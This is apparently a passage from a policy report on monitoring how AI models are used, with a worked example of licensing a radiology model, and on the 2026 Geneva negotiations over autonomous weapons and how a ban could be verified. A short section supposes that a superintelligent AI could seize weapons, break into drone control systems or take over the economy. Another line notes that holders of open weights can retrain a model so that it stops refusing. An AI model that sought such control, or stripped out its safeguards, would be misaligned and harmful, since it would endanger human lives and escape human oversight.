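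The model's provider sees the most, as long as it runs the model on its own servers. Every request comes from an account, and the provider can measure, inspect or refuse it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon document about their services. All four identify the account behind a request, though this falls short of the identity checks that regulators require of banks. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days. However, the provider does not see what a customer does with the answer, and a customer can split a suspicious job between several accounts.

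A cloud operator that only rents out chips sees less. It knows who is paying, how many chips they use, for how long and in which region, but it does not ordinarily look at the data. Some operators also sell access to other companies' models, and fuller records of that use may exist. But when Google's cloud logs requests to such models in full, it writes the log to a database the customer owns, so an inspector would need the customer's cooperation or a legal order.

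The organisation that uses a model knows best what it is used for. A hospital, for example, can say which doctor made a request, about which patient, and what happened next. But the rule restricts that same organisation, so its records need to be checked against someone else's.

The company that sells an AI application chooses its underlying model, its standing instructions and the kinds of input it accepts. An inspector can buy a copy and test all this without anyone's permission. But once a customer installs the product on their own machines, the seller may learn nothing about how people use it.

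Chips are easier to monitor than people, but the computation they run does not reveal its purpose. A neural network performs the same kinds of multiplication whether it is reading an X-ray or drafting a threat, and only the numbers differ. Some large models route each request through a few specialised sub-networks, and a log of which ones ran might distinguish programming from conversation. Ansari lists this as a possible monitoring method, though none of the four companies offers it to customers. Even a perfect version would identify only the type of task, not the reason for it. For example, the computation would be identical if a hospital read a chest scan to treat a patient and an insurer read the same scan to refuse the patient cover.

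### What is feasible now

Ansari sorts 20 measures for governing AI in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is:

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A major provider already runs the underlying technology | 15 | Usage records, account identification, access licences, output filters, suspension of customers |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from sealed hardware of which model is running |
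| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy metering for each request |

The top row is encouraging, but Ansari is rating whether the technology exists and treats resistance to cheating separately. For example, a company can report its own test results today, but nothing in its report proves that the tests took place as described. The ratings are also one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

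How well the measures resist cheating depends heavily on who is cheating. Ansari judges 13 of the 20 adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers, because nearly all of them rely on the server operator being honest.

Privacy also limits these measures. Ansari notes that reading individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that the law on it is unsettled. To confirm that nobody was using a chatbot for a forbidden purpose, an authority would have to read a great many innocent conversations, or have software read them.

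A provider that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how the model is used. Anyone can download the file and run it without an account, so there are no central logs and nobody can cut off a user who breaks the terms. The licence may forbid certain uses, but its author has no way to notice a breach. The other three parties can observe use only in some cases. There is no cloud operator if the user owns the computer, and no application seller if the user writes the software. Ansari concludes that there is no shared means of monitoring a model on a private machine, and relies instead on controlling the chips.

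Anyone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, and can run it without any filter the developer supplied. Controls outside the model work only if someone else runs them. This is a serious gap in any regime based on permitted use, because such a regime constrains customers of closed models but relies on everyone else to comply voluntarily.

### A model licensed only for radiology

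Suppose a regulator licenses a model only for reading medical scans, and a hospital wants to use it. An inspector could gather evidence at every stage, but the quality of the evidence would vary.

During training, the inspector can ask for the list of data sources, the filter settings and the records of each training run. If the developer made the model by pruning or retraining a general one, the records should identify the original model, and the inspector should assume that the new model has kept the original's abilities until tests show otherwise. The developer supplies all these documents and could leave something out.

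Tests before release give better evidence. A narrow model has an advantage when it is tested on the scans it was built for. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that an auditor can measure and certify such a system's behaviour, provided that the inputs resemble its training data. The inspector should also test what the model is not supposed to do, with questions on programming, chemistry or law. A bad score could mean that an ability is absent or only that it is suppressed. To tell the difference, the inspector can retrain a copy on those subjects and record how much training it takes for the abilities to appear. The inspector should run these tests in person, because a developer's own report proves little.

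Once the model passes, the regulator can store a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. How useful the fingerprint is later depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts it, the inspector can ask for account records and logs, and within a few years perhaps for proof from the hardware that the approved version is running. If the hospital runs it on its own servers, the inspector has to visit, compute the fingerprint of the installed file and trust that this is the file in daily use.

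In the hospital, the most useful check may be to compare the number of requests the model handled with the number of scans taken, since hospitals record every scan. If the archive holds 10,000 scans for the month and the model handled 40,000 requests, somebody has to explain the difference. The application can also accept only image files from the scanners and return answers only on a standard form. These limits restrict a truly narrow model very well. They restrict a general model less, because it can read a typed question from a photograph, so the software should check that each image came from a scanner.

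The licence should say which scans it covers. *RADE* (2026) warns that a specialised model may be excellent on familiar cases but unreliable on slightly different ones. It recommends defining which cases people trust the model with, watching for drift, and passing other cases to a broader model or a person. For a model trained on adults' chest X-rays, the inspector could look for children's scans in the logs and check that a radiologist handled them. This protects patients and produces a record of what the model was used for.

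If logs were deleted after 30 days, an annual inspection could check only the last month of use, so the licence would have to require longer storage. Since the logs contain medical records, the inspector would need to be bound by confidentiality and would probably read a sample. Even a complete log would not show whether the hospital had passed the results to an insurer. The inspector would have to trace the results through other departments and talk to the staff to find that out.

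None of these checks would find a second copy of the model. If an employee takes a copy of the weights home, the hospital's server still runs the approved file and its requests still match its scans. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers removes that risk, but then the patients' scans have to leave the hospital.

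## What a ban on AI weapons would forbid

Confining AI to specialised tasks would still allow many weapons, such as a drone that can only recognise tanks and fly into them. Diplomats and campaigners therefore define the weapons they want to restrict by what the machine does.

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. Once somebody activates the weapon, it does both with no further human action. A drone that takes off, avoids hills and lands by itself does not qualify if a pilot picks the target and fires. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, and Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) that the American defence department expects some not to use it.

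### Geneva, the Pentagon and the campaign

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a definition by consensus. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

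An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which covered only the parts a weapon needs to work. It excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The new wording could also include a loose network in which one sensor spots a vehicle, a distant computer classifies it and the nearest launcher fires. The group's chair said that the two wordings meant the same thing, which EJIL: Talk! doubts. The test is what the combination is capable of, so a radar might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply data to one.

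The word "identifying" may narrow the definition, because a state could argue that its weapon only selects and attacks targets if a person has already described what to look for. The chair put the word back into the draft before a consultation in January 2026, where some participants objected, according to Acheson (2026), *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. To stop states from arguing this, the draft included a clause under which a weapon can still be autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

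The United States has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

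These definitions may soon change, if they have not already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or gave operators less room for judgement.

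Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without "meaningful human control" over it. The campaign wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal but regulated.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Diplomats call the combination of prohibitions and regulations the two-tier approach. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered in Geneva, describes it as a valuable framework. Supporters still disagree about what to prohibit.

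The December 2025 draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It would also prohibit using any autonomous weapon where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. All of this is already illegal, so the prohibited tier would mostly restate existing law.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target, but it may be full of civilians by the time the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to change in this way.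 The July 2026 draft contained neither proposal. After the group adopted its report, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The December draft also contains an odd exception that would let states keep small numbers of prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said the idea came from the treaty banning cluster munitions. According to Acheson, critics replied that the draft had left out that treaty's reporting requirements.

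For the weapons that remain legal, the draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A person in the chain of command would have to assess whether an attack was lawful, and commanders would have to limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The machine could not significantly change its own mission, and people would have to be able to switch it off in time, or it would have to disable itself. How much human control is enough depends on the setting. A gun on a warship far out at sea might need little supervision, while the same gun beside a civilian airport would need a great deal.

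In the final week, delegates debated changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate said the old phrase invited people to read it as requiring continuing human control over the weapon, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Britain's delegate added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. Under the new word order, a limit in the software can more easily count as control. In a later statement, also transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the adopted wording creates no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

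The ICRC partly agrees. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander could therefore comply by choosing the place, time and targets carefully and then letting the weapon run, which is much less than many people would expect from the words "human control".

The adopted elements are not binding, and the CCW's review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

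### A mine, a gun, a drone and a list

A landmine can explode years after it is laid, under whoever steps on it. If selecting a target means only reacting to a signal, a mine is an autonomous weapon, and one of the worst. But a pressure plate does not identify anything, so the Geneva wording probably excludes simple mines. The American directive excludes mines by name. These exclusions matter less than they might, since other treaties deal with mines. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is almost exactly how the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty describes an anti-personnel mine.

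The missile-defence gun is an easier case. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Once the crew activates the gun, it selects and attacks targets by itself. Singapore's delegate pointed out in Geneva that air defence may allow only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. The gun probably meets the Geneva definition, because it could also hit crewed aircraft. Meeting it would not make the gun illegal. The gun defends a small area, its crew can switch it off, and missiles are military by nature, so it could satisfy even the ICRC's stricter rules. The American directive treats it as an autonomous weapon under an operator's supervision and exempts such defences from the senior review.

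The drone is harder to classify. Suppose a pilot marks a particular lorry, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone follows that lorry and hits it. A person selected the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the American directive, like a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose. If the lorry instead disappears behind a building and the drone attacks a similar one, the drone selected the target. The same drone with the same software may be able to do both. If so, it is an autonomous weapon on a literal reading of the Geneva text, which classifies weapons by what they can do, even if its pilots always mark the target. The American directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do, so the drone could still qualify as one because of its settings and manual.

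In the fourth case, software proposes a long list of targets and an officer approves each one. At ten seconds per target, the officer can get through 360 in an hour. Because a person intervenes, this would not normally be an autonomous weapon under either the Geneva text or the directive. But ten seconds is hardly enough to read the evidence, and people tend to trust a machine's suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. Under the December draft, states should reduce that bias. In September Bangladesh's delegate warned against human involvement that becomes "merely remote or procedural". An approval like this would probably not meet the campaign's standard of meaningful control.

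An army that approved targets this way could gain much of the speed of an autonomous weapon and still record a human decision for every strike.

### How much wider "no weaponisation" would be

People who call for "no AI weapons" or "no weaponisation of AI" may want to ban much more than autonomous weapons. The table compares a ban on autonomous weapons with a ban on every use of AI as a weapon or as part of one.

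| Use of AI | Who chooses the target | Autonomous weapons ban | "No weaponisation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadying and steering a remotely piloted drone | The pilot | Does not apply | Applies |
| Recommending targets | An officer, from the software's list | Does not normally apply | Applies |
| Advising on a nuclear launch | A political leader | Does not apply unless the AI can launch by itself | Applies |
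| Breaking into computers | A hacker or the AI | Does not normally apply | Applies |
| Designing a pathogen | Whoever releases it | Does not apply | Applies |

These uses are dangerous for different reasons. In nuclear command, the main fear is that a false warning or bad advice could lead to war within minutes, even if crews keep full control of their missiles. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. With pathogens, the danger is the knowledge a model supplies. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the finished weapon, so a new rule would have to restrict the model or access to it. The American directive does not cover cyber capabilities.

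A ban on all weaponisation would also be far harder to define. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the spies who exploit them. An army may use a general model to translate documents, order spare parts or write the software for a missile, and somebody would have to decide which of these uses count as weaponisation. The narrower ban has hard cases too, but they at least concern particular machines.

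### Human dignity

The argument from dignity holds that nobody should kill a person without recognising the victim as a person and deciding that this killing is justified. An autonomous weapon only matches sensor data to a target profile. If both claims are right, using the weapon wrongs the people it kills, even when they are lawful targets and it makes no mistake.

One objection is that ordinary war is hardly better, since an artillery crew fires at a point on a map and never sees who dies there. If a machine would kill fewer bystanders, people nearby might reasonably care more about surviving than about who made the decision. Supporters of a ban can reply that an officer at least decided to shell that place at that time, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose its victims long after anyone last checked the area. The difference shrinks if the commander limits the weapon to a small area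 and a few minutes.

The dignity argument also does not explain by itself why the proposed rules should treat people and vehicles differently. It gives a reason to object to machines that hunt individuals, but a ban on targeting people would still let a machine destroy a tank with its crew inside, and it is not obvious why the crew's dignity counts for less.

### The laws of war

The legal argument for a ban rests mainly on two rules of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Supporters of a ban argue that applying these rules requires judgements about particular circumstances, that machines cannot make those judgements reliably, and that the person who launched the weapon cannot make them either if circumstances have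 since changed. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because the weapon would have to spare civilians as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

Opponents answer that machines may do better than soldiers, who get tired and frightened and sometimes take revenge. A machine can wait before it fires, since it has no life of its own to protect. According to the United Nations' transcript, Russia's delegate claimed in September that these weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. But greater precision only helps if the weapon has chosen the right target. A missile that hits within a metre is no improvement if its software mistakes a farmer with a spade for a soldier with a rifle, and every copy of that software may make the same mistake.

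AI has improved so quickly that it would be rash to justify a permanent ban by its poor recognition of targets. Proportionality may be a harder problem to solve, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage on which to train a machine. Even so, this argument depends on evidence, and anyone who relies on it alone should be willing to reconsider if machines come to make fewer unlawful attacks than people do.

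Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions, arguing that existing law already applies in full. On this view, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already illegal. Austria replies that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. States have agreed on more specific rules before, banning blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel mines in 1997, although the general laws of war already covered both. But Austria's argument only supports a treaty that adds to existing law, because one that repeats it would leave most differences in interpretation in place.

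### Responsibility for unlawful killings

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family. The argument about accountability goes as follows:

1. Somebody should answer for an unlawful killing.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. The commander did not expect the attack and the programmer did not intend it, so a court may be unable to convict either.
4. Armies should therefore not use weapons that leave nobody to answer.

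Panama's delegate similarly said in Geneva that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime. The objection is that the law already allows people to be held responsible. The December draft confirms that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and requires states to ensure that individuals are accountable. A commander who releases a weapon with unpredictable effects has done wrong even without intending a particular death.

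That works for a reckless commander, but less well for a careful one whose weapon passed its tests, behaved properly a thousand times and then failed. The manufacturer may also escape responsibility. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the experts' 2026 report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop these systems. Governments could partly fix this by naming a responsible officer for each mission, keeping records and making manufacturers liable. Accountability is therefore a better argument for regulation than for prohibition, except where a weapon is so unpredictable that no officer could fairly take responsibility for it.

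### Cheap mass killing and fewer soldiers' deaths

The strategic argument for a ban is that autonomous weapons would let a small group kill on a scale that used to require an army. A thousand remotely piloted drones need many pilots, any of whom might refuse an order or report it, but one person could launch a thousand drones that choose their own victims. Small drones are also cheap. The ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous anti-personnel weapons, and that police could start using them, although the law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort.

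One objection to a ban is that terrorists do not obey treaties and can buy drones, cameras and small computers in shops. Supporters can reply that armed groups often fight with weapons that states made, sold or lost. If armies did not mass-produce autonomous weapons that hunt people, there would be fewer to steal. This would help less if amateurs could easily convert shop-bought drones into such weapons, and better software makes that easier.

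Armies have good reason to want these weapons, because a machine can do the most dangerous work in place of a soldier. Remotely piloted machines already save some soldiers' lives, but they fail when an enemy jams the radio link, so a ban would expose soldiers to danger that these weapons could spare them. However, a government that expects few of its own soldiers to die may be more willing to start a war, and the people on the other side would suffer most of the harm.

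### Whether a superintelligence would need the weapons

Some people who worry mainly about superintelligence think a ban on AI weapons would not affect whether humanity survives. They argue that an AI strong enough to defeat humanity could build weapons, take them or persuade people to supply them, and might not need any if it could gain control of the economy. They also argue that people would eventually stop a weaker AI, even if armies had already given it weapons.

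This is a good reason not to rely on a weapons ban for protection against superintelligence, but it is a poor reason to reject the ban, because an AI that people eventually stop could still kill millions first. At some stage, an AI may also be able to win only with existing weapons, since building its own would take time and might attract attention. Even then, a ban on autonomous weapons would help only a little, because it would leave remotely piloted drones in service, and an AI that broke into their control system could use them too.

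## Negotiating and verifying a weapons ban

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade in a forum where any one of them can block an agreement. If they agree on a ban, finding out whether a particular weapon chose its own target may be harder than reaching the agreement.

### A convention that works by consensus

The CCW dates from 1980. Its main text mostly sets out procedures, and its five protocols each restrict one category of weapon, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). (Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the November outcome.) States that join the convention choose which protocols to accept. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

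The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, which gives a reluctant government more power than it needs to protect itself. A government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could decline to join it, but by withholding consensus it can also stop all the others from adopting one under the convention. The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, is from 2003.

There is still a reasonable case for the consensus rule. The states with the most advanced weapons take part because nobody can outvote them, and a treaty they helped write would change more than one they ignored. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW was the best possible platform and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

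### From 2014 to the experts' report

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the members then set up the Group of Governmental Experts. Campaigners hoped that the 2021 review conference would open treaty negotiations, but it gave the group ten more days of meetings instead. Stop Killer Robots called this outcome shockingly short of what the world needed.

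The group's next mandate, from 2023, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it over three years, during which the group met formally for 30 days. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

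The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after the late deletions that Austria complained about. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the text as "significantly watered down". The report recommended that the November conference endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, how the group should continue, but it did not recommend negotiating a treaty.

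### How many states wanted a treaty

The published counts of countries supporting a binding instrument measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that had expressed support at some time, including countries outside the CCW. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 that, halfway through the November conference, supported negotiating one or were open to doing so.

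On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution asked only for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, none of which voted against the resolution, resisted binding rules in Geneva (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

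### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new weapons, instead suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with the draft due in 2028.

Russia first raised a different objection, about when and how observers could speak. The EU, which attends the CCW as an observer, had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia held up two smaller CCW meetings by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the day, and that the whole observer session stop if any state complained that a speaker was being political. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI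 weapons treaty* that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and that the United States also objected. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

Russia then blocked the conference's own agenda on Monday 16 November. Delegates got round this by meeting informally, without the observers. The wording then changed as follows, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

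1. Early in the week a clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening the main phrases were in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
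4. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3.30 a.m. both had gone. The final text tells the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

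A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that states that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of Russia's delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The final mandate runs for two years, and the experts will report in 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished. That decision also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol.

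The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty five years later. Losing the word "protocol" is more serious, because a protocol would have bound the states that joined it.

The group has made a little progress since 2021, when its task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). It has since moved on to elements of an instrument and now to an instrument. At that speed, a treaty could easily arrive after the weapons are in general use. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

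### What the objecting states say

Russia regards the existing laws of war as sufficient. It accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also wants any rules to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, which would leave a state at war a good deal of freedom.

The United States favours voluntary guidelines, and asked in November for five more years of talks on them. It argued in a 2018 working paper for the CCW that automation can spare civilians, for instance when a munition disables itself after missing its target or a computer estimates the effects of a strike more accurately than a person could. If so, a general ban would also forbid weapons that make war less deadly for civilians. This is a fair objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to Schialer's proposal, which left negotiators free to prohibit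 some weapons and regulate the rest.

Critics offer a simpler explanation. The American defence department set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and a country building a new branch of its forces has little reason to negotiate limits on it. The two explanations can both be true, because a government can believe that its weapons will be more precise and also want them before its rivals get them.

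Some of the resistance came from states that want rules but not a full treaty. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument". China neither led the opposition nor joined the campaign for a treaty. It had said in September that it hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate reached by consensus.

### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the convention lets states start negotiations without consensus. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the members agree, now at least 65, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots recommended this in August as a fallback, and supporters of a treaty appear to have the majority they need. But Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same way as the convention, which states approved by consensus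 in 1980, so an opponent could still try to veto a protocol when it comes up for adoption.

The General Assembly offers a safer route because it can decide by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly a few days later, where it passed by 154 votes to 3. A majority there could also set up a negotiating conference with its own voting rules, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The October vote, with 163 governments in favour, shows the Assembly's interest in autonomous weapons, though some of those governments might not vote for talks that bypassed the CCW.

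States that want a ban can also negotiate one outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's member states agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited any state that wanted a ban to negotiate one, and the Mine Ban Treaty was ready for signature in just over a year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's members failed to act in 2006, which led to a treaty in 2008. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and others to prepare a similar "parallel process" for autonomous weapons.

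### What a treaty without the military powers could do

The Mine Ban Treaty changed what armies did even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Its members, many of which had produced or used mines, destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty on cluster munitions also affected companies in countries that had not joined, such as the United States, where the last manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, partly because of political pressure.

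A treaty on autonomous weapons could work in similar ways. Members could forbid their own companies to make or export the prohibited types, and forbid their banks to invest in foreign companies that make them. An army that fights alongside an ally outside the treaty would have to decide which of that ally's operations its soldiers could support. Members could also adopt rules that would have been dropped in talks requiring consensus, such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

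A treaty banning AI weapons would be weakest in the places most at risk of war. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared a Russian attack. They would probably be just as reluctant to give up drones that keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. As long as Russia stayed out of the treaty, it would not protect Ukrainians from Russian weapons.

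Stigma may also be harder to create for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Mines maim farmers and children for decades, and campaigners used photographs of the victims to argue for a ban. An autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one, so a journalist photographing the scene could not tell which had been used.

### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Treaties that limit missiles or warships rely on objects that inspectors can count, but an autonomous weapon may look exactly like one the ban allows. For example, a drone with a camera, a small computer and a radio could have one mode in which a pilot watches the video and presses a button to attack, and another in which the drone's software picks the target. The difference may be one menu setting that an army could change in a few seconds. An army could also add the second mode with a software update after an inspection.

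A demonstration flight can show inspectors that a pilot is able to fly a drone, but not that the drone lacks an autonomous mode. To rule that out, inspectors would have to read the software and confirm that every other drone of the type ran the same version. The software also contains some of an army's most valuable secrets, including how the drone recognises a tank, what camouflage confuses it and how it resists jamming. An enemy who learned these things could defeat the weapon, so even a government that kept the rules would have good reason to refuse inspectors access.

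Since the September definition depends on what a weapon can do, inspectors would have to check each weapon's capabilities. That is difficult, but in principle they could do it in peacetime by examining a drone directly. If a rule permitted the capability and restricted only its use, inspectors would not have to check for it, but they would have to find out what happened in each attack.

Battlefield evidence seldom shows whether a person or the weapon chose the target. If a drone hits a lorry in an area where jamming had cut all radio links, no pilot was controlling it at the end, but a pilot may have marked the lorry before the link failed. A memory chip in the wreckage might hold the answer, unless the explosion destroyed the chip or the drone was designed to erase its data.

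The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, has studied how states could verify agreements on AI. It is far more hopeful about verifying agreements that cover AI in large data centres than those that cover AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A data centre stays in one place and uses a lot of power, whereas a drone's computer may be no larger than a phone's, and armies may own hundreds of thousands of drones.

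### Records that a person ordered the attack

Since looking at the weapon reveals so little, some researchers would check the decision to use it. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that every remotely operated weapon keep a sealed record of each attack. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The system records what the operator saw, who the operator was, and when that person ordered the attack.
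2. The army keeps the record secret, but computes a digital fingerprint of it and promptly sends that to an international body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents.
3. If somebody later alleges an illegal attack, the body asks for the record of that particular attack.
4. The body computes the fingerprint again. If it matches the one it received at the time, nobody has altered the record since.

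This protects military secrets well, because inspectors see only a few records, and only after the event. Random checks could supplement the complaints. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 drone strikes in a month and inspectors pick 50 at random. If one strike in 20 was not ordered by a human, the inspectors would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one such strike. If it was one in 100, the chance would fall to about 40%.

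The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of strikes and can recognise a false record. Neither assumption is safe. A matching fingerprint proves that a record is old, but an army could have software press the button in an officer's name and seal a record saying the officer did it, and the fingerprint would still match. The army could also leave strikes off the list, and investigators would then need outside evidence, such as satellite images, intercepted radio traffic or defectors, to find them.

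The records would also include many approvals that took ten seconds. They would show that a person had pressed a button and how long the evidence had been on the screen, and a treaty could set a minimum viewing time. Showing that the officer had thought about the evidence would be much harder.

Designers could instead build the weapon so that it physically cannot arm its warhead without a human order. The arming circuit could be separate from the main computer and require a coded signal from the operator each time. Inspectors could examine that circuit without reading the targeting software. But jamming the signal would then stop the weapon from arming, so a government losing a war would be tempted to remove the circuit.

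Some rules are easier to check than a requirement that a human make the decision to attack. If a treaty banned weapons that target people, a small drone with a fragmentation charge and software for recognising human figures would be strong evidence of a breach, regardless of who was flying it. Treaties could also limit how long a weapon may search or how far from its launch point, and other countries can sometimes observe evidence of both. Governments could also exchange the results of the legal reviews many already carry out on new weapons, though each would choose what to disclose.

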